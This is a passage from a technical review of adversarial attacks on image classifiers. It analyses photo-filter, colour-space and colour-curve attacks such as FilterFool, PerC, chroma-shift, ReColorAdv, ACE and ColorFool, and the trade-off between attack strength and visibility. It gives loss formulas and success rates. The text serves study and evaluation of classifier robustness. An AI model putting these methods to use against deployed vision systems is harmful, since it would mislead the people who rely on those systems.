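Shamsabadi and colleagues added the SSIM term because squared error alone can leave artefacts in smooth areas. The term compares the two residuals rather than the two images. Their definition uses one mean and one variance for the whole picture instead of small windows, so it gives smooth areas no extra weight.

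### Pushing the label out of its group

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and 130 of them are dog breeds. An attack that changes the predicted label from one terrier breed to another counts as a success, although the new label is still a dog. FilterFool therefore sorts the labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles, and tries to change the prediction to a label in a different group.

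Its semantic loss adds up all the positive scores in the original group and subtracts the highest score outside it:

L_sem = Σ max(z_i, 0) over the group − highest z_j outside the group.

Suppose the scores are 8 for beagle, 5 for terrier, −1 for poodle, 4 for cat and 2 for van. The semantic loss is 8 + 5 + 0 − 4 = 9. If an attack swaps the scores of beagle and terrier, the label changes but the semantic loss is still 9. To lower the loss, the attack has to reduce the dog scores or raise a non-dog score.

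The ordinary attacks mostly changed the predicted label to another in the same group. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start, changed ResNet50's prediction on every image but moved it to another group on only 40.5%. It changed the predicted breed for 336 of 390 dog photographs to another breed. FilterFool changed the group on 99.9% or 100% of images, depending on the filter. A version of BIM that targets the least likely label came close, at 96.9%, so much of FilterFool's advantage comes from choosing a distant target.

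The semantic loss also changes which labels rank just below the top one. With nonlinear detail enhancement, the correct label stayed among ResNet50's five highest-scoring labels for only 2.6% of images, compared with 81.4% when Shamsabadi and colleagues treated every label as its own group.

### How the threshold and the filter's strength set the balance

The full loss is L_str + L_sem. Training stops when the classifier is wrong and L_str is below a threshold τ, or after 3,000 steps. The threshold is 0.04 for detail enhancement, 0.003 for the log transformation and 0.0005 for gamma correction.

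Write r = δ − δ_e for the difference between the network's output and the filter's residual. Then

I + δ = I_e + r.

The adversarial image is the filtered photograph plus an additive perturbation r. The filter accounts for most of the visible change, and r adds whatever else is needed to fool the classifier. The threshold limits r, and the filter's strength sets the size of δ_e.

The thresholds only make sense if the squared error is averaged over all pixel values. A total squared error of 0.0005 would be hundreds of times smaller than the rounding error from saving the image with 8 bits. If the thresholds are averages, they allow a typical error per value of up to about 51/255 for detail enhancement, 14/255 for the log transformation and 6/255 for gamma correction. The detail-enhanced images probably ended well below their limit, because their SSIM with the filtered images averaged 0.97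 or more.

Even the strictest threshold allows a large r. An r with a typical size of 5.7/255 has an L2 norm of about 8.7, compared with 6.1 for changing every value by 4/255. An attacker who knows an undefended classifier rarely needs that much. A tighter threshold would keep the perturbation closer to the filter, and a tight enough one would leave only the plain filter.

FilterFool succeeds almost every time against the classifier used to make the images, even with a weak filter, so a stronger filter helps little there. With a stronger filter, the images mislead other classifiers more often and withstand defences better, but they look less like the original photograph.

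### Six per cent and one hundred per cent

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FilterFool on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each category, against ResNet50, the smaller ResNet18 and the older AlexNet. At the main settings, each of the four filters changed each classifier's answer on at least 99.9% of images.

The plain filters changed ResNet50's prediction much less often. The log transformation changed it on 6% of images and nonlinear detail enhancement on 29%. Stronger settings raised the rate for gamma correction to 39% (γ = 5) and for linear enhancement to 51% (α = 5).

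The log transformation gives the clearest comparison between a plain filter and FilterFool's imitation of it. Both had an SSIM of 0.97 with the original photographs, but the filter misled ResNet50 on 6% of images and the imitation on 100%. The high SSIM doesn't show that either change is hard to see, because SSIM is not very sensitive to smooth changes in brightness, which are what a log transformation makes.

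The success rate here is the share of images whose predicted label changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct. ResNet50 labelled 72.6% of the original photographs correctly and AlexNet 51.7%. BIM changed every ResNet50 prediction but still left 8.2% of the images correctly labelled, because it turned some wrong predictions into right ones. The nonlinear version of FilterFool left 0.6% correctly labelled.

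### Transfer and the filter's own contribution

The four versions of FilterFool performed very differently against classifiers not used to make the images. In the table, each arrow points from the surrogate classifier to the target. SemanticAdv shifts all the colours in an image by the same random amount, and ColorFool recolours selected regions.

| Attack | ResNet50 → ResNet18 | ResNet50 → AlexNet | ResNet18 → ResNet50 |
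|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFool, log | 16.8% | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| FilterFool, gamma (γ = 0.5) | 29.2% | 40.2% | 23.7% |
| FilterFool, linear detail (α = 1) | 30.3% | 40.2% | 24.5% |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | 40.7% | 52.3% | 33.1% |
| BIM | 12.7% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| EdgeFool | 35.7% | 51.2% | 27.8% |
| ColorFool | 34.6% | 59.2% | 22.3% |
| SemanticAdv | 54.0% | 77.0% | 42.2% |

Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the better transfer to larger perturbations, and all four versions beat BIM. But the plain filter accounts for much of that transfer. Nonlinear detail enhancement alone changed ResNet50's prediction on 29% of images, compared with 33.1% for the FilterFool version made for ResNet18 and 32.4% for the one made for AlexNet. The learned part added only three or four percentage points. With the log transformation, it added about nine points, from 6% to around 15%.

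A limit on pixel changes doesn't always prevent transfer either. A single-step FGSM attack aimed at the least likely label transferred from ResNet50 to ResNet18 on 48.3% of images, more than any version of FilterFool. The FGSM attack succeeded on only 85% of images against ResNet50 itself.

The semantic loss raised transfer by 8% compared with the version that treats every label as its own group, but it was still hard to move another classifier's answer to a different group. Images made for ResNet50 with nonlinear enhancement did this 22.1% of the time for ResNet18 and 28.7% for AlexNet. The rate for the log version was between 8% and 9%.

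### What 33 viewers compared

To test how well FilterFool imitates its filters, Shamsabadi and colleagues showed 33 people pairs of images for seven seconds each, alongside the original photograph. One image in each pair came from the ordinary filter and the other from FilterFool. The researchers asked, "Are there any differences between these two filtered images?" They used 15 pairs for each of the four filters, chosen equally from those with low, middle and high SSIM. On average, 83.4% of the answers were "no".

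The question therefore concerned r, the gap between the filter and its imitation, not the whole perturbation δ. Someone could see that both images were darker than the original and still correctly answer "no". The result is evidence that FilterFool imitates filters well, but not that people would miss the change to the original photograph.

The 83.4% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, and the study doesn't mention any pairs of identical images, which would have provided one. The sampling was fair, though, since a third of the pairs came from the images that matched their filter least closely.

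SCOOTER had people rate single photographs as real or modified. It didn't test EdgeFool or FilterFool, but participants would probably have rated even a perfect imitation of a strong photo filter as modified. Fazlija and colleagues told participants that image filters count as modifications. Before the main test, participants had to pick out the edited photograph in at least five of six pairs, and some of the edits were ordinary photo filters.

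### Bit reduction, median filters and JPEG

Shamsabadi and colleagues next applied three simple defences to the finished images before classifying them: a median filter, JPEG compression and bit reduction, which stores each colour value with fewer levels. The table shows attack success rates on ResNet50 for one setting of each defence. SparseFool changes only a few pixels, but by large amounts.

| Attack | 3 bits per channel | 3 × 3 median filter | JPEG, quality 50 |
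|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFool, log | 41.3% | 42.8% | 33.0% |
| FilterFool, gamma | 45.4% | 49.7% | 41.8% |
| FilterFool, linear detail | 51.5% | 53.7% | 41.3% |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | 66.7% | 48.5% | 54.1% |
| BIM | 52.7% | 46.5% | 40.2% |
| SparseFool | 38.6% | 22.6% | 31.2% |
| ColorFool | 65.4% | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| SemanticAdv | 70.1% | 69.7% | 66.2% |

The log version, with its high SSIM of 0.97, did worse than BIM against all three defences. The gamma and linear versions also did worse than BIM under bit reduction. None of the four versions matched SemanticAdv against any defence, and only the nonlinear version beat ColorFool, narrowly and only under bit reduction. FilterFool had the higher success rate without a defence, but the defences reduced its rate more.

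The defences cause some of the remaining errors. Reducing images to one bit per channel pushed every attack's success rate above 92%, because little of the picture was left to recognise. Compression at quality 50 does less damage, but SparseFool still succeeded 31.2% of the time. If compression removes most of SparseFool's isolated pixel changes, the log version's 33.0% may be largely errors that compression would have caused anyway.

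Another test used a ResNet50 adversarially trained on BIM images. ColorFool, SemanticAdv and the gamma version of FilterFool each succeeded on more than half of the images, while DeepFool, which searches for the smallest possible perturbation, and the FGSM variants succeeded on less than 20%. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the perturbations. The comparison doesn't include the plain gamma filter, so it's unclear how many of the errors caused by FilterFool come from darkening the photographs and how many from the learned pattern.

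These results are mainly of historical interest. AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet50 from 2015, and purification with diffusion models now cleans images much better than a median filter does. The attack was also weak because FilterFool produced its images without accounting for the defences. An adaptive attacker could include JPEG compression in the training loop, using a surrogate gradient, or compute the images on the adversarially trained network.

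### Later attacks that use filters and edits

An attacker can also adjust a real filter instead of imitating one. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) uses versions of five Instagram filters, including Clarendon and Gingham. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate settings, tunes two numbers for each filter. One controls the intensity of the effect, and the other, s, blends the filtered image x* with the original:

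x + s · (x* − x).

The perturbation is exactly s times the filter's residual, with no hidden r. The attacker can't adjust individual pixels, but a photo app could have produced everything in the result.

Xie, He and Fang (2023), in *RetouchUAA*, gave the attacker more control by imitating how a photographer works. Their attack divides the image into five overlapping regions by colour and edits each with a sequence of up to 30 operations, such as changes to hue or white balance. The choice of operation is discrete, so they use Gumbel-Softmax, a random sampling method that still provides a gradient. A separate network, trained on professionally retouched photographs, estimates how far the result is from a professional style, and the attack adds that distance as a penalty.

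RetouchUAA misled three classifiers on 98.6% to 100% of images. For images made to fool Inception-v3, removing the style penalty raised transfer to another network from 22.9% to 25.5% and success after JPEG compression from 41.4% to 50.8%, while an automatic naturalness score fell from 64.0 to 62.8. As with FilterFool, the constraint had little effect on success against the known classifier, which was 98.6% with the penalty and 99.1% without it.

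A much simpler attack learns the filter's own weights. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, compute the perturbation with a single convolution,

δ = x ∗ k,

where k is a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 weights for each colour channel. They choose k to raise the classifier's loss over a set of training images, minus a penalty λ‖k‖². A larger λ gives a fainter pattern and fewer errors. Once they have k, it works on new images without further optimisation, whereas FilterFool needs up to 3,000 steps for each.

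One 3 × 3 filter learned against ResNet50 has negative weights in the centre and corners and positive weights between them. With the largest weight scaled to an absolute value of 1, the nine sum to only 0.10. The weights therefore almost cancel in areas of even brightness, and the filter responds mainly to fine detail, so this attack also hides its pattern in the image's texture.

Warnecke and Rieck report success rates of 30% to 80% for 3 × 3 filters in their summary and 45% to 94% in their introduction. They made most comparisons at a PSNR of 20 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25/255 per value. They call such changes hardly noticeable in one place but acknowledge visible blurring in the examples. At 20 dB, the filter learned on ResNet50 was 93% and 82% as successful on the other two networks as filters made for those networks, but at 30 dB it was only about half as successful.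 The filters learned on the other two networks transferred about equally well at both levels. Warnecke and Rieck present the attack as a lower bound on what an attacker can do, not as a rival to stronger methods.

By September 2026, attackers could search over edits described in words. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to propose changes to a photograph's background, weather, or materials and colours, and an image generator to make them. The attack uses only the classifier's scores. It keeps the edits that bring the classifier closest to an error and combines them, using at most 100 queries per image.

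The attack by Song and colleagues succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight classifiers, including ConvNeXt and Swin, which are newer than those in the FilterFool tests. Successful attacks needed between 6 and 15 queries on average. The edits are far larger than FilterFool's r, and a new background or a change in the weather is obvious beside the original. Song and colleagues aim instead for edits that look natural, which they judge using the language model and automatic quality scores rather than human viewers.

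## Do colour changes allow a larger perturbation to go unnoticed?

Warps and photo filters usually change brightness and colour together. An attacker can instead put most of the change into colour. People see fine detail much less sharply in colour than in brightness, so a fine colour pattern can change the pixel values more than a brightness pattern can while the picture looks the same. Broad colour shifts, such as turning the sky green, are harder to hide.

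### Separating brightness from colour

Red, green and blue values mix brightness with colour. YCbCr, a colour space used in JPEG and video, separates them:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

Y is the brightness, with green counting most and blue least. Cb and Cr record how far the blue and red values are from Y. Aydin and Temizel (2023) explain in *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces* that image formats often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. One common scheme keeps one pair of colour values for every four pixels, which halves the data, usually without visible damage.

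CIELAB, or Lab, also has one channel for lightness (L, from 0 to 100) and two for colour: a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) designed it so that equal numerical distances would look about equally large. They don't quite, so the CIE later introduced a corrected distance, CIEDE2000. It compares two colours by their differences in lightness (ΔL), chroma or colour strength (ΔC), and hue (ΔH):

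ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) ].

The weights S and R_T depend on the colours and come from large studies with people. For example, a given difference in chroma counts for less between two vivid colours than between two greyish ones.

*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) illustrates the problem with RGB distances using a small patch of vivid green, with the values (15, 240, 15) out of 255. Random noise of up to 15 in either direction makes the patch look speckled when added to the green channel, but the patch looks untouched when the same noise is added to the blue channel. Every Lp norm is the same in both cases, but by the formula for Y, a change of 15 in green alters the brightness by 8.8, while the same change in blue alters it by only 1.7.

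### PerC: minimising the colour distance

Zhao and colleagues built two attacks on this idea. The first, PerC-C&W, is the Carlini–Wagner attack with the perceptual colour distance in place of the L2 norm. It minimises

‖ΔE(x, x′)‖₂ + λ · f(x′).

ΔE(x, x′) lists the CIEDE2000 distance at each pixel, and f falls as the score of the attacker's target label rises relative to the other labels' scores. The right λ varies from image to image, so the attack has to repeat the optimisation with different values of λ.

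The second attack, PerC-AL, avoids this search by alternating between the two goals. It starts from the original photograph and repeats these steps:

1. If the classifier doesn't yet give the wrong label, change the image to lower the loss for that label.
2. If it does, change the image to reduce the colour distance instead.
3. Clip the values to the valid range and round them to 8 bits.

The image therefore keeps crossing the boundary between the two labels in smaller and smaller steps. At the end, PerC-AL returns the successful version with the smallest colour distance.

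The table shows results for four attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, using 1,000 photographs, each with a chosen wrong label. DDN is an efficient attack that minimises the L2 norm. All four attacks succeeded on every image.

| Attack | L2 norm | Largest change (out of 255) | Total colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
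| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

PerC-AL's largest change was about twice the size of DDN's, but its total colour distance was half as large. It is less clear whether anyone would see the difference. The typical colour distance per pixel, over 299 × 299 pixels, was 0.37 for DDN and 0.19 for PerC-AL, and people often treat a CIEDE2000 distance of about 1 as just noticeable. Both perturbations are faint on average, so what a viewer notices depends on where the changes are concentrated. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that PerC-AL's advantage may not be great when perturbations are small.

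The case for PerC is stronger when the wrong label must lead by a wide margin, which takes a larger perturbation. With a required lead of 40 in the scores, the colour distance was 242 for Carlini–Wagner, 136 for PerC-C&W and 115 for PerC-AL. The PerC versions also look cleaner in the sample images.

The larger changes in RGB improved transfer only slightly. Even with the wide margin, PerC-AL images made on Inception-v3 misled VGG-16 only 7.2% of the time and ResNet-152 2.4%, compared with 5.1% and 1.7% for Carlini–Wagner.

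The paper reports no test with viewers, and an attack that minimises CIEDE2000 is bound to do well on CIEDE2000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that PerC has trouble in smooth areas with weak colour. They tried giving less weight to colour differences in textured areas, which moved more of the perturbation into those areas.

### Chroma-shift: warping only the colour

A warp can exploit the same weakness in human vision. Ordinary warps such as stAdv move brightness and colour together, so they bend visible edges. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen et al., 2021) converts the image to YUV, a close relative of YCbCr, and warps only the two colour channels. The colour shifts slightly while outlines and shading stay in place.

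Like stAdv, the attack optimises a displacement for every pixel, but it does not penalise jagged movement. A stricter version limits each displacement to less than one pixel horizontally and vertically. The table compares both versions with stAdv and Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR10 any wrong label counted as a success, while on the larger ImageNet photographs the attacks had to produce a specific, chosen label.

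| Attack | CIFAR10 success | CIFAR10 LPIPS | ImageNet success | ImageNet LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
| Chroma-shift, below one pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

Chroma-shift had less than half the LPIPS distance of stAdv at a similar success rate. Its improvement over the additive Carlini–Wagner attack was much smaller, and there was none on CIFAR10.

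Aydin and colleagues also tested visibility by showing 77 participants an original photograph beside a second image, with no time limit, and asking whether the second was the same or slightly distorted. Participants answered "the same" for 87% of identical copies, 78% of chroma-shifted images and 51% of stAdv images.

When false alarms are measured on the identical copies, the sensitivity score d′ is about 0.4 for chroma-shift and 1.1 for stAdv. Warping only the colour therefore made the change much harder to see, but not invisible. The test used only ten photographs, and the researchers had already excluded 97 of the dataset's 1,000 images because they had little colour.

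Those exclusions matter because the attack cannot change a greyscale image, which has no colour to move. In their follow-up, Aydin and Temizel kept all 1,000 images, of which 3.2% were greyscale. Warping colour in YCbCr and Lab succeeded on 95.0% and 95.7% of images, compared with 100% for an ordinary RGB warp. When they required a lead of 10 in the scores and limited displacements to less than a pixel, success dropped to 47.0% and 53.2%, compared with 99.7% for the RGB warp. Apart from the greyscale images, many of the failures were images with a nearly uniform colour.

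The follow-up reports a much larger improvement in LPIPS, from 0.327 for the RGB warp to 0.019 for the YCbCr version. But Aydin and Temizel had removed stAdv's smoothness penalty, which is meant to prevent visible distortion, so the 2021 comparison is fairer to ordinary warping.

Colour warps can also change the brightness they are supposed to preserve. If a white pixel takes its colour values from a pure red neighbour, converting the result back to RGB gives about (434, 179, 179), but the maximum red value is 255. Clipping red to 255 produces pink, and brightness (Y) falls from 255 to about 202. Aydin and Temizel report visible artifacts from such out-of-range colours.

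### ReColorAdv: one colour map for every pixel

PerC and chroma-shift can change neighbouring pixels differently. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, instead apply a single function f to every pixel:

(x₁, …, x_n) → (f(x₁), …, f(x_n)).

If the function f turns one shade of red into a lighter one, it does so wherever that shade appears. Shadows and outlines mostly survive because f changes similar pixels in similar ways. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people will therefore tolerate a larger change than they would if each pixel changed separately.

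Their attack, ReColorAdv, stores f as a grid of sample colours. In RGB the grid has 25 × 25 × 25 points, and the attack chooses a new colour for each. For a colour between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the eight surrounding ones. Two constraints keep the map mild. No grid colour may move by more than a fixed amount in any channel, and a penalty discourages neighbouring grid colours from moving in different directions:

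L_smooth = Σ ‖(f(g_j) − g_j) − (f(g_k) − g_k)‖₂,

where the sum runs over neighbouring grid points g_j and g_k. The attack minimises the classifier's lead for the correct label plus 0.05 times this penalty.

In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi allow each channel to change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual budget of 8/255. They prefer CIELUV, another colour space with a separate lightness channel, because the RGB version left bright green patches in a sample image. ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR10 network from 92.2% to 5.9% in RGB and 3.0% in CIELUV. An additive attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced it to 0%, so the larger budget did not make up for having to change all pixels of the same colour in the same way.

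Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining the two kinds of change can produce images that neither could produce alone. Their theorem covers the simple case of a greyscale image where the additive attack may change each pixel by up to ε₁ and the function may multiply all pixels by one factor between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, with ε₂ greater than ε₁. It holds if at least one pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

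Combining a colour function with an additive attack can produce changes that neither can make alone. Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.8, with limits of ε₁ = 0.03 on the additive attack and ε₂ = 0.1 on the function. Darkening both by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. The additive attack alone can't produce this result because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, which is more than ε₁. The function alone can't either, because it would have to multiply the first pixel by 0.96 and the second by 0.9.

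The theorem doesn't show whether the extra images fool a classifier or escape notice. The combination also allows a larger total change than either part, since a pixel of 0.8 can now change by 0.11. Laidlaw and Feizi found evidence that the combination is useful by varying both limits in experiments. For a given error rate, using some of each gave the lowest LPIPS, though they didn't test this with people.

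### Is colour really the safer place to hide?

Laidlaw and Feizi report that changes in brightness are usually less noticeable than changes in colour, while chroma-shift is based on the opposite claim. Their finding probably applies to broad changes, and the claim behind chroma-shift to fine noise. People see colour at low resolution, so they miss fine colour noise where fine brightness noise would look like grain. But a slightly darker photograph could pass for one taken with a shorter exposure, while a broad shift in hue makes skin or grass look wrong. *ALA* (2022) relies on this tolerance for brightness changes, altering an image's lightness rather than its colour to try to keep it looking natural.

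ReColorAdv's limit on colour change is less certain. Laidlaw and Feizi scale the CIELUV channels to run from 0 to 1 and allow each to change by up to 0.06, which they describe as 6 units of lightness but only 3 of each colour coordinate. Under their scaling formula, 0.06 would be 12 units of each colour coordinate. If the code follows the formula, the attack allowed more change in colour than in lightness.

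Even so, much of ReColorAdv's effect comes from changes in brightness. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that converts every image to greyscale before classifying it, so only changes in brightness could affect its output. The attack still reduced this network's accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%.

### Adversarial colour filters

Photo editors often adjust colours with a curve that assigns a new value to each old one. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turn such a curve into an attack called ACE. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and draw a straight line within each. The parameter θ_k is the amount by which the curve rises over piece k, so a value x in that piece becomes

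F(x) = θ₁ + … + θ_{k−1} + (Kx − (k − 1)) · θ_k.

The parameters can't be negative and must add up to 1. The curve therefore never falls, and black and white stay the same. If every θ equals 1/K, the image doesn't change.

With four pieces and the parameters 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, a value of 0.6 lies in the third piece and becomes 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52. This is a change of about 20/255, but it adds no grain to the picture because every pixel with the value 0.6 in that channel changes by the same amount.

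ACE uses gradients to minimise

f(F(x)) + λ · Σ (θ_i − 1/K)²,

where f is again the Carlini–Wagner loss. The second term is the parameter penalty, which pulls the curve back towards the straight line. Zhao and colleagues chose 64 pieces and λ = 5. A smaller λ raised the success rate, but removing the penalty altogether produced unrealistic colours.

ACE succeeded on 93.2% of images against Inception-v3, while BIM, the iterative additive attack, succeeded on 99.1% with a budget of only 2/255. The same ACE images misled ResNet50 16.4% of the time and AlexNet 41.1%, compared with 5.0% and 8.2% for BIM. ACE's higher transfer rates came with much larger perturbations, with an average L2 norm of 40.6 compared with 3.1 for BIM.

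*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) offers a better comparison, using a later version of the attack called AdvCF. AdvCF replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on each parameter, and the paper gives the iterative additive attack a budget of 16/255. Under these settings, the two attacks transferred about equally well to ResNet50, at 35.8% for AdvCF and 34.5% for the additive attack. AdvCF remained far ahead on AlexNet but fell slightly behind on VGG19 and DenseNet121. Much of ACE's earlier advantage therefore came from its larger perturbations.

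The attacker can also make the colour curve imitate a popular filter by penalising the distance from the filtered photograph. Instagram's Nashville filter alone reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2%, and AdvCF images in the same style reduced it to 8.7%. This resembles FilterFool's approach, but AdvCF uses only a colour curve, without a learned pixel pattern on top.

### SemanticAdv and ColorFool: visible but natural

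Other attacks allow visible changes as long as the subject stays recognisable. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, convert the image to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Their attack, later known as SemanticAdv, shifts the hue of every pixel by the same random amount and the saturation by another, then checks whether the classifier errs, which requires access only to its predictions. It makes up to 1,000 attempts, starting with little or no change in saturation and gradually allowing more.

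Colour shifts cut the accuracy of a CIFAR10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift fooled it on more than 14% of images. Hosseini and Poovendran call the results natural-looking, but Laidlaw and Feizi point out that some have green skies and purple grass.

Keeping the value channel fixed does not keep the brightness fixed either, because "value" in HSV is the largest of the three RGB components. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum value of 255, yet their luma (Y) is 226 and 29. A shift in hue can therefore make an object look much darker or lighter.

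Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, tried to rule out the strangest colours. A segmentation network first divides the photograph into regions. ColorFool then leaves L alone and shifts a and b by a random amount in each type of region:

- It doesn't change people at all.
- Vegetation must stay between green and yellow.
- Sky and water must stay between green and blue.
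- Everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour.

ColorFool allows larger colour shifts with each attempt until the classifier makes a mistake. Against ResNet50 on ImageNet, it succeeded on 91.7% of images, while a version without protected regions succeeded on 94.8%. The rules about natural colours therefore lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues measured image quality with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a photograph. On ImageNet, ColorFool's images scored 5.24, slightly above the 5.23 of the originals. But the version without protected regions also scored 5.24, although the researchers describe its colours as unrealistic. The NIMA score evidently does not reflect the unrealistic colours that ColorFool was designed to prevent.

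### Which recoloured photographs people prefer

The AdvCF paper compares colour attacks using human viewers, a test that most of these attacks lacked. Zhao and colleagues first adjusted four colour attacks so that their images fooled other classifiers at roughly similar rates. The fourth was cAdv, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), which removes a photograph's colour and uses a neural network to recolour it in a way that misleads a classifier.

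They then showed online workers an original photograph above two attacked versions and asked which would be more acceptable to share on social media. The study used 222 photographs and kept answers from the 262 workers who had reliably recognised pairs of identical images. The table shows how often people preferred each attack in the row, along with its success against the classifier used to make the images.

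| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Preferred over ColorFool | Preferred over AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 93.0% | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0% | 69.7% | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | 88.7% | 60.1% | – |
| ColorFool | 60.2% | – | 39.9% |

People also preferred cAdv to ReColorAdv 55.7% of the time. ColorFool came last despite its rules about natural colours. Zhao and colleagues found odd colours on objects that the rules don't cover, and visible seams where the segmentation network had drawn an outline wrongly. ReColorAdv's images tended to look like faded pictures, which people seem to mind less.

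These are preferences between altered images, so even the preferred images may be easy to spot. ReColorAdv also needed a limit of 0.18 in CIELUV, three times its original setting, to match the other attacks in transfer. Its images would presumably have looked better at 0.06. The study had no additive attack for comparison. In the SCOOTER study, none of the three recolouring attacks produced images that passed as real.

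AdvCF lost to cAdv mainly when its curve gave a familiar object an unnatural colour. A curve changes colours without regard to the objects in a photograph, so a face and a wall of the same colour change in the same way. cAdv's changes are more local, but they can show up as blobs of colour that don't match any change in brightness.

Some odd colours may be hard to avoid because classifiers rely partly on colour. When Bhattad and colleagues steered a classifier towards "golf cart", cAdv tinted the whole photograph green, probably because golf carts usually appear on grass. Their images also fooled other classifiers more often when the colour changes were larger.

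## Does a stronger attack have to be more visible?

A larger perturbation budget usually makes an attack both more successful and easier to see. But a more successful attack isn't necessarily more visible, because a better method can mislead classifiers more often with a fainter pattern. Most published comparisons give every attack the same budget, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack succeeds more often because its method is better or because it changes the image more.

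### A limit or a penalty

Let V(δ) be any measure of how visible a perturbation is, such as its L∞ norm or its LPIPS distance. An attacker can set a limit v and raise the loss as far as possible within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to V(δ) ≤ v.

Alternatively, the attacker can set no limit but subtract a penalty for visibility:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · V(δ).

PGD works within a fixed limit on perturbation size, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, stAdv and ACE use penalties. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) write out both forms in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* before choosing the limit.

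A perturbation's score is its loss minus λ times its visibility, so a larger λ penalizes visibility more. Suppose an attacker has three perturbations to choose from, with visibilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and losses of 4, 6 and 7. At λ = 5 they score 3.5, 5 and 5.5, so the attacker picks the most visible one. At λ = 15 they score 2.5, 3 and 2.5, so the attacker picks the middle one. At λ = 30 they score 1, 0 and −2, so the attacker picks the least visible one.

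A limit can select some compromises that a penalty can't. If the middle perturbation had a loss of 5 instead of 6, a limit of 0.2 would still select it, but no value of λ would, because it would beat the faintest one only if λ were below 10 and the most visible one only if λ were above 20.

Relaxing the limit can never lower the best achievable loss, because every perturbation that met the old limit also meets the new one. So strength and invisibility conflict for any single attack that finds the best perturbation available.

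### The Pareto frontier

Comparing attacks requires testing each at more than one setting. One result dominates another if it is at least as successful and no more visible, and better on at least one of the two measures. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto frontier. Researchers trace a single attack's frontier by running it at many budgets and plotting success against visibility.

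The following numbers are invented to show how this can change a comparison.

| Budget | Attack A: success | Attack A: LPIPS | Attack B: success | Attack B: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 15% | 0.03 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 8/255 | 25% | 0.08 | 75% | 0.12 |
| 16/255 | 35% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.29 |

Each attack becomes more visible as it becomes more successful. At any shared budget, B is both more successful and more visible than A, but B at 4/255 still succeeds more often than A at 16/255, with less than a third of the LPIPS distance. If B has the higher success rate at every level of visibility, its frontier lies wholly above A's, and the attacker has no reason to use A.

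### Twenty-three attacks at one budget

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023; journal version 2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks with plain PGD. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255, used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and started from the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers measured PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, a colour distance, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's features for the whole set of attacked images with those for the originals.

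PGD had the best score on every measure except SSIM, where two versions of the RFA attack beat it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current transfer attacks sacrifice imperceptibility for transferability.

The table shows six of the attacks. MI adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. FIA disrupts the surrogate's most important internal features, RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and CDA trains a network to generate the perturbation. ViT is a vision transformer, a different type of network from the surrogate.

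| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on ViT | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 21.2% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| MI | 55.8% | 31.4% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| DI | 69.8% | 36.9% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| FIA | 88.4% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.225 |
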